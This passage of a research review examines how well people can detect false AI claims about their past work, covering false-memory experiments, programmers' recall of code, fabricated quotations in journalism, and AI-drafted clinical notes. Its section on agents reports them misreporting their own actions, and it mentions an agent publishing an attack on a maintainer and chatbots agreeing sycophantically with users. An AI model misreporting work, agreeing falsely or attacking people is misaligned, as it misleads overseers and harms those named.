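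That writer would find it hard to check the claim if an AI later said, "You thought the film was bad." The review supports the claim, and the writer did think so by the end. But the claim leaves out an opinion they held only at the start and never wrote down.

### Chatbots that plant false details

In the experiments on writing, the AI changed how people expressed themselves or what they thought. Two other experiments tested whether a chatbot can make people remember things that didn't happen, but neither concerned the participants' own work.

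In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security-camera film of an armed robbery at a shop. One group took a memory test immediately. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these was whether there was a security camera in front of the shop where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Because the question seems to be about the camera, people may absorb the detail about the car without considering it. In the same way, the question "Did the legal team comment before you approved the March change?" could lead someone to accept an approval they never gave.

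One group answered the questions on a form, and another answered them in a chat with a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The last group used a chatbot based on a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone said there was a camera, the chatbot might say they were correct, add that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praise their attention to detail.

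| What people did before the memory test | False details accepted the same day | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Answered questions on a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Answered a scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Talked to the language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These figures are average shares of the five false details, not shares of the people who believed them. Results for the scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from those for the form, so chatting in itself probably made little difference. The agreement and the extra detail raised the number of errors. People who had talked to the language-model chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had answered no questions, and they were still more confident a week later.

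On the same day, people who used the language-model chatbot made more than three times as many errors as people who were asked no questions, but after a week they made fewer than twice as many. The gap narrowed mainly because people who had received no false information made almost twice as many errors after a week as they had on the same day. For work done months ago, ordinary forgetting could matter as much as anything the AI adds.

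The researchers supplied the chatbot's false details and told it to agree with everyone. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, but many language models tend to agree with their users. If an assistant wrongly tells someone that they approved something, and they answer "yes, I think I approved that," the assistant may reply as if the approval were settled and add a plausible reason for it. By the time a colleague asks about the approval, the person would have heard the false claim twice and agreed with it once.

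*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) used written material, which is somewhat closer to an AI's summary of a report. Its 180 participants each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Two groups then read an AI's summary of the article, and two others discussed the article with a chatbot. In each pair, the AI was accurate with one group and mixed false points with true ones with the other. A fifth group had no summary or discussion. All participants then said which of 15 points, ten real and five false, had been in the article.

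Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest real ones. A "yes" from them was therefore weaker evidence that a point was real. They were also the least confident group overall. In the robbery experiment, by contrast, the chatbot made people surer of their errors, perhaps because it praised their answers, while this one contradicted what they had just read.

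The results for the misleading summary are less clear. The paper's abstract states that the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Whether a misleading summary causes false memories matters because many people who check an AI's account of their work read one summary and never discuss it.

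Someone who wrote an article should be harder to mislead about it than someone who has read it once. But the readers took the test in the same session as the reading, while an author may face the question years later and remember less. Neither experiment shows which difference has the larger effect.

### The experiment nobody has run

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether people can recognize false claims that an AI makes about their real past work. In *The AI Memory Gap*, people judged their own texts, but they were asked a neutral question and no AI made any claims. In *Aligning to Illusions*, annotators missed 91% of the false statements about their own choices, but those statements came from a web page and concerned choices they had just made.

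A survey experiment comes closer in one respect, because an AI told people what they had said and asked them to confirm it. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,800 Americans to answer questions in their own words about subjects such as the country's most important problem, the economy, and their job. For about a third of them, a chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked whether the category was right. Three human coders later sorted a sample of 100 answers to each question.

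| What the answer was about | Respondent said the chatbot's category was right | Most coders agreed with the chatbot's category |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 95.9% | 79.7% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Reason for that view | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| Preferred news source | 93.0% | 60.9% |
| Occupation | 91.8% | 77.9% |

Respondents said yes almost regardless of the question, while the coders' agreement varied by 30 percentage points. Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey says. If the coders were right, respondents must have accepted most of the chatbot's mistakes. For the reasons people gave about the economy, the coders disagreed with a third of the categories and respondents rejected fewer than 4%. Even if every category respondents rejected was wrong, they accepted nearly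 nine out of ten wrong ones. The same calculation gives about six out of ten for whether the economy was doing well, the question on which respondents and coders were closest.

The coders may not always have been right, though, because they saw only a few typed words, while respondents knew what they had meant. Respondents may also have understood the question as "is this close enough?", and when they did reject a category, they often chose a similar one, such as inflation instead of jobs. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, since coders decided that between 10% and 40% of answers fitted none of the categories, depending on the question, and respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time.

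Forgetting can't have been the main cause, because people had typed their answers only moments before. They had little at stake and wanted to finish the survey. Many people asked to confirm an AI's summary also have little at stake and want to move on. A programmer who could reject a false description of a function, and would if a customer had lost money, may click "yes" to get on with the next task.

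The missing experiment would be fairly easy to build from these parts. Researchers could ask people to bring reports or code they finished some months ago, and have a language model read the files and write true and false statements about them in the confident style assistants use. Some participants would judge the statements from memory, and others with their files open. A third group would get neutral questions instead, to show how much of the error comes from the AI's assertion and how much from forgetting. The researchers would also need to record how much effort each piece of work took and whether an AI helped make it, since both seem likely to affect the results.

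## Surveys and interviews with programmers about their own code

Researchers can use version histories to check what programmers remember of their work, but few have done so. Oertel and colleagues reviewed a catalogue of 95 experiments on how people understand code and found none that measured how well people understood their own code. Outside programming courses, most of the evidence on how programmers remember their software comes from one survey and one set of interviews, both with Jacob Krüger as first author.

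### How familiar old code feels

*Do You Remember This Source Code?* (Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of developers from ten open-source projects. The researchers invited 722 developers, received 78 replies and kept 60. Each developer named a file they had worked with and, without opening it, rated how well they knew it, from 1 if they barely knew what the file was for to 9 if they knew its purpose, its structure and how the rest of the project used it. The researchers treated the ratings as percentages, so that a 5 counted as 50%, and looked up when each person had last changed the file.

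They then applied a forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed in the nineteenth century:

R = exp(−t/s)

R is the share of the original familiarity that remains, t is the number of days since the last change, and s is memory strength. A larger s means slower forgetting, and when t equals s, about 37% remains. The researchers' best estimate of s was 65 days, the median for the 27 developers who had changed their file on only one day. This gives:

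- after 30 days, R = exp(−30/65) = 0.63, or 63%
- after 90 days, R = exp(−90/65) = 0.25, or 25%

Developers lose half of their familiarity with a file in about 45 days, but this estimate depends heavily on whom the researchers counted and what they asked. For all 60 developers, the median time for familiarity to fall to 37% was 90 days. When the researchers asked how long it takes to forget half of a file, the typical answer was 30 days, which would leave only 12% after 90 days. The 45-day estimate also can't hold beyond 150 days, because its curve then falls below the lowest rating on the scale.

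Returning to a file makes a large difference to how familiar a developer is with it. Familiarity rose with the number of days on which a developer had changed the file (a correlation of 0.67) and with the share of its lines they had written (0.55). One developer who had changed a file on eleven days still rated their familiarity with it 8 almost ten months after the last change, whereas the curve for a single change would have predicted about 1%.

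The developers rated how familiar the code felt, but nobody tested what they knew about it. Some may have given a low rating only because they knew they hadn't opened the file for months. To remove careless replies, the researchers excluded 14 people whose answers about the file's length or the date of their last change were far off. This may also have removed some of the people who had forgotten the most.

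### What programmers recall correctly

In *What Developers (Care to) Recall* (2020), Krüger and Hebig interviewed 17 experienced developers to test how accurately each remembered a system they had worked on. An interviewer chose files and methods (functions that belong to a larger unit of code) without showing them to the developer. The developer answered questions from memory, and then the two marked the answers together against the code and version history.

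On average, the developers' answers were 80% correct. They scored at least 79% on every question about the system's architecture (its main parts and how they fit together). They were also very good at saying what a file was for and what data it changed. They scored between 55% and 75% on the details of methods, such as which parameters (inputs) a method needed and what type of data it returned. Fewer than half could say when a file had last changed or how long it was, but more than 80% could name a file that had changed recently.

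Fuzzy-trace theory would predict much of this, because a file's purpose is its gist and a list of parameters is closer to verbatim detail. The developers also remembered more of what they considered important, and few thought it important to memorise parameters that anyone can look up. But the marking may have widened the gap, because the developers helped decide whether their answers were right. They had more room to be generous about a file's purpose, which often has no single correct description, than about a list of parameters.

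The sample was small and probably favoured developers who would remember their code well. The researchers interviewed people they had worked with, and 11 of the 17 systems had fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Eight had only one active developer, who would almost certainly know who owned a file. Someone who works with fifty colleagues on a million lines of code would probably score lower.

Accuracy on questions about code had no clear relation to the time since the developer had last edited the file. This seems to contradict the survey, in which familiarity faded within months. However, the interviews included only 46 files for this comparison, and people who run a small system by themselves tend to return to the same code, which the survey linked to slower forgetting. Programmers may also feel they have forgotten code when they can still answer questions about it. The survey's figure of 25%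 after 90 days does not predict how many questions a programmer would get right.

The developers' opinions of their own knowledge did not predict their scores either, although with 17 people the researchers could have detected only a strong relationship. Eight developers rated their knowledge lower after the questions than before, and only one rated it higher. Some said the questions had exposed gaps in their knowledge. Four admitted that their ratings were mostly guesses.

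The interviewers asked open questions, such as "Which parameters does this method need?", so the scores are neither hit rates nor false-alarm rates. They still roughly indicate how many people could reject a false claim. If everyone who knew a detail rejected a false statement about it, and everyone else accepted it, the false-alarm rate for details of methods would be between 25% and 45%. In practice, some people who don't know would look at the code, which would lower the rate. Others might know the answer but agree with a confident statement without consulting their memory, as many people did in the choice blindness experiments.

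### Which claims memory can check

The interviews suggest that a programmer should check different claims in different places. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example of an AI's statement | Developers' answers from memory | Best way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Your file checks customers' passwords" | Among the most accurate | Memory, with a quick look at the code if it matters |
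| Design | "All requests pass through one main file" | At least 79% correct on each question | Memory for a small system, the code for a large one |
| Parameters and results | "Your function returns null when the list is empty" | 55–75% correct | The code, or a test run |
| Dates | "You last changed this file in March" | Fewer than half correct | The version history |
| Reason for a change | "You added the limit because a server crashed" | Good for a recent change of the developer's choice, untested for old ones | Notes from the time, then memory |

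Programmers can check a claim about what a function does now by reading the current code, but to check what it did in March they have to open the March version, which is kept in the version history. Often the reasons for a change can only be remembered, because the short message a programmer attaches to it may be no more than "fix login". The interviews provide little evidence of how reliable those memories are. The developers did well when they could pick a recently changed file and explain why it had changed, but an AI might ask about a change that the person has had no reason to think about for two years.

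Many statements combine several kinds of claim. An assistant might say, "In March you made the login function return null so that the phone app would stop crashing." The programmer may clearly remember the crashes, and that memory can make the date and the return value seem right too. It would be safer to check the three claims separately, looking up the date and the code and using memory for the reason.

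### Code written with an AI's help

Krüger's two studies date from before coding assistants were common, so the developers had mostly written their code themselves. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people searched for planted errors in code they had written by hand or made with a chatbot, and in a piece of code they had never seen.

| | Written by hand | Made with a chatbot | Never seen |
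|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Finds that people put down to remembering the original | 59.3% | 34.3% | Does not apply |
| Marked places that were in fact correct | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People who had worked with the chatbot kept much of the author's advantage, but relied less on memory to find the errors. They also rarely objected to correct code, while people judging a stranger's code did so much more often. This suggests that having worked on something helps people avoid false denials as well as false confirmations. Still, the participants knew that the code contained errors and had it in front of them. Someone answering a colleague's message about a function from last spring may have neither advantage.

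Many participants didn't notice the difference in their own understanding. Of the 33 who rated their understanding, 18 gave the same rating for the code they had written and the code they had made with the chatbot, and three gave a higher rating for the chatbot code. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since people who rated their understanding one point higher on a five-point scale found each error about 20% faster. But participants could be wrong about where code came from. One said that human code was easier to understand than generated code, and gave as an example the unseen piece, which a language model had also written.

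Using AI seems to impair memory of exact lines more. Bergh asked students to write down a line from the program they had just submitted. Of those who had worked without AI, 85% recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. Two days later, the figures were 65% and 45%. By then, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line even partly, compared with 4% of the others. The students without AI also spent longer on the tasks, about 24 minutes instead of 16, which may explain some of the difference.

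If an AI quotes a line and tells one of these students "you wrote this", the student may not remember the wording at all. But these were beginners solving short exercises. A professional who reads and rewrites a chatbot's code over several weeks might remember far more of it.

Other experiments give mixed results, though they tested people on libraries or existing programs rather than their own code. Oertel and colleagues describe one in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar library. Those with an AI assistant understood the library less well, especially if they had let the assistant write the code. In another, with 15 people, an assistant improved performance but not understanding, though participants who often checked its work understood more. A third, with 21 people, found no major difference. So how people use an assistant probably matters more than whether they use one.

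### When an agent writes the code

An agent can write thousands of lines that the person named as their author has never read. The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, shows how far this can go. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving its code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the work took 11 days with Sumner supervising:

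535,496 ÷ 11 ≈ 48,700 lines a day

Sumner would have had to read about 51 lines a minute for 16 hours a day to get through that much. The full task was even larger, because the port added more than a million lines. The agents' speed also varied. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, they finished a first translation in about two days, or roughly 268,000 lines a day, and then had to fix about 1,600 errors that prevented it from running.

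Sumner himself worked mostly at a higher level. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, ran a trial on three files, and then spent many days watching the agents, reading samples of their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Two other instances of Claude reviewed each piece of code, and the project's existing tests checked the result. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in presenting the port as a success, but the argument here depends only on the port's size and speed.

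Suppose an AI later tells Sumner, "You wrote this function, and it closes the connection before it frees the memory." Sumner could confirm having ordered the port and chosen its rules. Sumner might also remember the function's purpose, having written the first version of Bun, because the agents translated it file by file and kept its structure. Someone who asked an agent to build a new program from a one-line request would have much less to remember.

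Knowing the old version could even make it harder to check details. In one function, the Rust code automatically released memory that another part of the software was still using. The code looked plausible, and one of the reviewing instances of Claude caught the error. A programmer who remembered the Zig version would have known what the function was meant to do, but that would not have revealed the fault. If an AI wrongly said the new function behaved like the old one, its description would match what the programmer remembered and be very hard to reject.

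"You wrote this" can mean that someone typed the code, asked for it, read it, approved it, or merely owned the account that saved it. Only some of these leave the person with a memory of the code. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted 15,800 changes in one month of 2026 from an automated account called "robobun" and 790 from Sumner's account. Piirainen also quotes a post by Sumner saying that most proposed changes to Bun by then came from "Claude prompting Claude". Having a separate account for the agents shows which changes they made through it, but the count doesn't show how many of the 790 Sumner typed.

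When an agent works under a person's account, the change history can be misleading about what that person knows. Krüger and colleagues found that developers felt more familiar with a file if they had changed it on more days. Some software tools use change histories to find the best person to ask about a piece of code. But an agent can make hundreds of changes while the person learns almost nothing, so a tool that counts changes could send the question to someone who has never read the file.

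### What agents report about their own work

People who don't read an agent's code often rely on its summary of what it did, and the summary can be false. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected. These posts contained 6,623 complaints, of which 679 (10.3%) were about an agent misreporting its own actions. One agent said it had updated 15 files when it had left one of them unchanged.

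The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work. People post about failures that annoy them, and they can complain only about those they notice. The researchers asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure, and the users generally thought the more serious kinds were harder to notice. They rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the complaints suggest.

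The same study shows how little people may remember about working with an agent. Before giving any examples, the researchers asked the 73 users to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. Mittal and colleagues conclude that the examples helped people remember. That is likely, but a realistic example can also make an event that never happened feel familiar, and nobody checked the answers against records. The users didn't agree with everything, since only one of 14 said that an agent had exposed private information.

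An agent's false report can later become a false statement about a person. Suppose the agent that missed a file commits the change under the user's name with the message "Updated all 15 files". Six months later, another assistant reads the message and tells the user, "You updated all 15 files in March." The user may well remember this, because they read the agent's summary at the time. But the memory and the message come from the same false report, so their agreement is not evidence that the claim is true.

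Anyone who looked beyond the message would still see the error in the version history. The history also contains the diff, a list of the exact lines that changed, which the version-control software produces by comparing the files. One participant in the study by Mittal and colleagues now reads the diffs before saving an agent's changes, instead of trusting the agent's summary. This takes time, and no one could do it for every line at the speed of the Bun port. But someone checking one claim about one file needs to read only a small part of the history.

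## Invented articles and quotations put to the people they name

Programmers can settle many questions about their past work by opening a version history, but the records of journalists and the people they quote are scattered across archives, broadcasts and other people's notes. Since 2023, several of them have had to say whether they wrote or said something that an AI had made up. Nobody has run an experiment on how well people can do this. These are the closest real cases, although nobody controlled what people saw or how they were asked.

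### An article missing from the archive

In 2023 a researcher asked the Guardian about an article that one of its reporters had supposedly written a few years before. Chris Moran, the newspaper's head of editorial innovation, describes the case in *ChatGPT is making up fake Guardian articles*. The reporter couldn't remember the article but found the headline plausible. Colleagues searched the newspaper's systems, found nothing, and concluded that ChatGPT had invented it. MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group* quotes Moran as saying that the piece "even seemed believable to the person who absolutely hadn’t written it".

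The reporter's failure to remember the article proved very little, because anyone who has published hundreds of articles will have forgotten some. The headline didn't show whether the article was real either, since a language model tends to invent things that fit the person. Searching the archive could show this, because a newspaper keeps nearly everything it publishes, so an article missing from its systems probably never existed. A search of someone's own folders would prove much less if they sometimes delete old drafts.

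People who trust the AI can also conclude that the archive is incomplete. Moran, quoted in Futurism, worried that invented articles could feed "conspiracy theories about the mysterious removal of articles on sensitive issues".

### Quotations from people the reporter never called

The people misquoted by the Cody Enterprise, a Wyoming newspaper, were better able to check the words attributed to them. Aaron Pelczar joined the paper in June 2024, his first job in journalism, and used an AI tool to help write his articles. CJ Baker, a reporter at the rival Powell Tribune, became suspicious of the phrasing and contacted the people Pelczar had quoted. Baker's article *After getting caught fabricating quotes, Cody reporter resigns* reports how seven of them, or their spokespeople, responded.

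| Person quoted | Response |
|---|---|
| Brandon McArtor, owner of a liquor store | He had never spoken to Pelczar, though he "very well could have said" the words |
| Christopher Conselice, astronomer | He had never spoken to anyone at the paper, or said anything similar to anyone |
| Robert Lunsford, American Meteor Society | He had never spoken to Pelczar, and the quotation was close to what he had told other reporters but didn't match it |
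| Lauren Stanton, expert on raccoons | She had not given the quotation to Pelczar or anyone else |
| Larry Eichele, prosecutor | He had not said it |
| Travis Crane, game warden | He had never spoken to the paper about the case, according to a spokeswoman |
| Mark Gordon, governor of Wyoming | His spokesman didn't know where the quotation came from, and later said Gordon had never commented publicly on the subject |

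The Enterprise's editor, Chris Bacon, then contacted people who had been quoted himself. They told him the quotations sounded like something they would say, but they had never talked to Pelczar (Hanson, 2024, *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes*).

It is easier to be sure that a conversation never happened than that you never said a particular sentence. Pelczar had worked at the paper for about two months, so McArtor only had to remember whether one reporter had called him within a few weeks. To be sure he had never used the words, he would have needed to remember everything he had said about the alleged theft from his store. People also tend to remember a call from an unfamiliar reporter about a crime against their business, so having no memory of one is good evidence that it never happened. A plausible quotation can make the words feel familiar,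 but it does little to make the call feel familiar. The Guardian reporter couldn't reason this way because writing an article was routine.

Someone who gives several interviews a day would find it harder to be sure that a particular conversation never happened. The governor's spokesman presumably relied more on the office's records of public statements than on anyone's memory of a call.

The words in a quotation may be real even if the conversation never happened. Pelczar quoted the bull rider Josh Frost as saying that all he had ever wanted was to ride bulls. Frost had said so to a Canadian newspaper almost seven years earlier, so he could truthfully have denied speaking to Pelczar but not saying the words.

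An AI's statements about office work differ in the same way. If it says "You told the legal team in March that the risk was acceptable", the person can try to rule out a meeting or message in which they said so. "Your report called the risk acceptable" gives them no such event to check, so they are in much the same position as the Guardian reporter.

### Quotations with a named source

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used graphing program Matplotlib, could check false quotations against a blog post he had written only days earlier. In February 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. The technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute and attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog post about it. Shambaugh reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the quotations were not his and that Ars Technica had never contacted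 him.

Shambaugh's site blocks AI tools from reading it, and he guessed that ChatGPT had invented the quotations when it couldn't open the page, much as it had invented a summary of Nilay Patel's article. Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, explained it slightly differently. He said he had been ill and rushing, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the post instead of a direct quotation, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Ars Technica withdrew the article and apologised to Shambaugh. It later dismissed Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

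When a quotation is credited to a named source, this kind of check is possible even if the work is old. In May 2026 The New York Times asked several people about quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, which he had researched and written with help from ChatGPT and Claude. Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said two quotations credited to one of her books were not in it and were also wrong. One implied that emotions are reactions, which she rejects, so her knowledge of her own position supported what the record showed.

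However, an AI may attribute a person's real words to the wrong source. Rosenbaum's book also quoted Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, and cited her book *Artificial Unintelligence*. The words were not in that book, but Broussard had said them in a 2023 radio interview. She told the Times that the quote looked like either an AI hallucination or a misattribution. If she had checked only her book, she could have wrongly denied saying the words.

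Sometimes the cited source does not exist. EFF, a digital-rights group, found that a news site had quoted one of its staff, Corynne McSherry, from an article she never wrote and had included a fake link to it.

### Searching for words that may not exist

Without a reliable source to check, a person may have to search everything they have ever said. Emily Bell, a journalism professor at Columbia University, tried this in March 2026. The Dutch newspaper NRC had been investigating its former editor, Peter Vandermeersch, and found invented quotations in 15 of his 53 articles, as Euronews (2026) reports. Seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never made the statements. Vandermeersch said he had worked from AI summaries without checking them properly.

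One quotation had Bell saying that the next frontier of journalism was "immersive understanding". When NRC asked whether she had said this, she replied "I certainly hope not", according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026). In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), Bell describes looking for an occasion when she might have said it. Google's AI-written search summary sent her to another person's speech, which quoted her on a different subject. She concluded that she had not said it on her podcast or, "as far as I can tell", anywhere else.

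That caution is sensible, since no search covers every panel and interview in a long career. Bell's article also shows how easily the wording of a phrase can change, because it gives the invented words as "immersive knowledge". Someone who searched for a real quotation with one word wrong might not find it, and might then deny having said it.

Lee McIntyre, who is also quoted in *The Future of Truth*, told the Times that the ideas matched his work but that he had never, to his knowledge, used one of the phrases.

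The writer Douglas Rushkoff had given an hour-long interview to the author of a book about AI and truth, so he couldn't dispute its quotations by saying they had never spoken. *Grifters Gonna Grift* (Rushkoff, 2026) doesn't name the author but cites the Times article about Rosenbaum's book. When Rushkoff saw his quotations before publication, they seemed badly wrong. One used the term "ground truth", which he says he has never used. He first assumed that transcription software had transcribed him incorrectly, and asked for the recordings. After some delay, he managed to convert them to text, but he found nothing close to the quotations.

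The author then suggested that the words might have come from Rushkoff's other work, and that changing them would be easier than searching for them. Rushkoff gave in and wrote new quotations to fit the chapter's argument. If the author used these, Rushkoff could truthfully tell a reader that the words were his, even though he had never said them in the interview.

### People who thought the words were theirs

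The writer Naomi Klein at first believed that an invented quotation was her own. It came from a widely shared graphic in which she seemed to accuse AI companies of taking people's writing without consent or payment. In July 2026 the American news programme Democracy Now! read it on air as hers, then found out that an AI had generated it. In the programme's correction, *Digital Doppelgangers*, Klein says she thought the words were hers because she had said very similar things. She describes the quotation as real statements "mixed and matched". It was much like a laboratory lure, because it was built from material already familiar to her.

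When Klein searched online for "theft tech", a phrase she knew she had used, Google's Gemini led her to other AI-generated material as the source of the false quotation.

In *I'm watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say*, the economist Yanis Varoufakis (2026) recalls a colleague praising a video of him giving a talk. At first he wondered when he had recorded it and found no fault with what he seemed to be saying. Then he noticed that the video showed him at his desk in Athens, wearing a blue shirt that had never left his island home. He could therefore reject the video without having to remember every talk he had given.

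Written claims rarely contain a detail as useful as the shirt. The Cody articles wrongly called Conselice a meteorologist and Lunsford a doctor. But reporters sometimes get people's titles wrong in genuine interviews too, so such mistakes are a reason to check further but don't prove that a quotation is false.

### Which cases become known

When the person named accepts an invented article or quotation as real, the case seldom becomes news. Usually somebody has to find the statement and doubt it, the person has to deny it, and somebody has to publish the denial. The Wyoming governor's staff learned of the false quotations attributed to him only when Baker called them. Alerts, which most people do not have, turned up other false quotations. In *Your Client Said What?*, the marketing strategist Weingarten describes learning of an invented quotation from an alert service after a different service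 had missed it. CJR's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) reports that Bell's research centre at Columbia set up automated alerts and found false quotations attributed to her on obscure websites.

People who know that an article or quotation was invented may also keep quiet. Vandermeersch admits in *I am admitting my mistake* that he knew some quotations were wrong and left them uncorrected until NRC's report. Rushkoff told one friend what he knew, in confidence.

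If 100 people each saw one false quotation under their name, and journalists reported a third of the denials, news coverage would leave out the other two thirds.

| | 10 people accept the quotation | 40 people accept the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| People who deny it | 90 | 60 |
| News stories about a denial | 30 | 20 |
| News stories about an acceptance | 0 | 0 |

The false-alarm rate is four times as high in the second case, but in both cases every story is about someone who recognized that the material was invented. Klein's mistake became known because the quotation had spread widely and she was willing to talk about it. An employee who wrongly confirms a sentence in an AI's summary will probably never find out about the mistake.

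The denials that reach the press also come from conditions that make it fairly easy to doubt a quotation. A reporter who asks "did you really say this?" gives the person a reason to doubt it, while an assistant usually presents its claim as fact. But people have a motive to deny a real quotation that makes them look foolish, and a false denial may go unnoticed if there is no recording.

Many more inventions probably never reach the people they name. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* describes an analysis led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University that found invented references in one in 277 papers indexed by the medical database PubMed in 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Some of these references presumably credit real researchers with papers they never wrote.

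### The broadcasters' audit

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC avoided this selection problem in their 2025 audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by judging good answers as well as bad ones. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They checked accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether an answer separated opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%. One answer could have several of these problems.

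The journalists had the reporting in front of them, since judging the sourcing meant comparing an answer with the articles it cited. They were also looking for mistakes, and their own organisation had published the reporting, so a colleague might have written it. Their task was therefore very different from that of the Guardian reporter, who had to start with a headline and a vague sense that it was plausible.

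The 45% measures how often the assistants went wrong, and the audit took the journalists' judgements as correct. The audit therefore can't show how many of those errors the journalists would have caught from memory.

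## Clinical notes and police reports drafted by AI and signed by the person they describe

Doctors and police officers who use AI to write up their work may be asked several times a day to confirm words attributed to them, which most journalists rarely have to do. The AI drafts an account of what they said and did, usually from a recording, and they sign it as their own. They often see the draft within hours of the events, so they should remember far more than someone asked about a three-year-old report. But their signature doesn't show whether they compared the draft with what they remember.

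### How an AI scribe writes a note

An AI scribe records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and turns it into a clinical note. The software transcribes the conversation and identifies the speakers. A language model then picks out what seems medically relevant and arranges it under headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician reviews the draft, edits it if necessary and signs it, and the note becomes part of the patient's record.

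Each step can introduce mistakes. According to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a scribe may transcribe the words correctly but attribute them to the wrong speaker, turning a doctor's question into something the patient reported. The note may still read naturally. Other mistakes are so obvious that a doctor could correct them without remembering the appointment. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that transcribed the drug name "pantoprazole" as the Dutch for "plant care", and "nebivolol" as a report that the patient was having no fun.

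### Errors in the drafts

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Some consultations were recorded with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote others. AI models compared the 565 notes with the transcripts, under instructions to dismiss a suspected error if they could reasonably defend what the note said. They still found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. The figure falls to 24.8% without invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got right.

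Several of the errors were false statements about what the clinician had done. Two of the products described physical examinations during telephone calls, though in one call the clinician had said aloud that they couldn't examine the patient. Another note recorded that the clinician had explained the risks of aspirin, when the clinician had only asked whether a previous doctor had done so. Another listed a heart test as done that day, though nobody had booked it yet. Most of these false statements resemble a good laboratory lure because they concern something the conversation did cover, such as aspirin or a heart test.

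The error rate depends on how strict the checker is. When Fox and colleagues rechecked a fifth of the notes under different standards, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Of two clinicians who reviewed samples, one upheld 20 of 21 errors and the other upheld all 12, but they also accepted all 13 suspected errors that the AI models had rejected. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone flags, much as survey respondents agreed with nearly every category a chatbot suggested.

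Notes that clinicians write themselves are also imperfect. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts. Every note differed from its transcript in some important way, with an average of 10.7 differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. No human confirmed these counts, and the scribes' notes were judged by a different standard, so the counts don't show which kind of note is more accurate.

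### Doctors checking their own visits

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians at a Californian health system to rate AI-drafted notes on their own visits. The physicians rated 356 drafts, half within 3.9 hours of the visit and a quarter more than 21 hours after it. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented information in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the AI had garbled or wrongly included real information. About 5% of the drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

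The physicians seem to have relied mainly on memory, since Taylor and colleagues list recall bias as a limitation and suggest that future studies use transcripts. Even so, their figure of 18% for omissions is encouragingly close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found with transcripts, though the two studies used different products and definitions. Taylor's physicians counted as an omission anything they would have included themselves, and nobody checked what they had missed.

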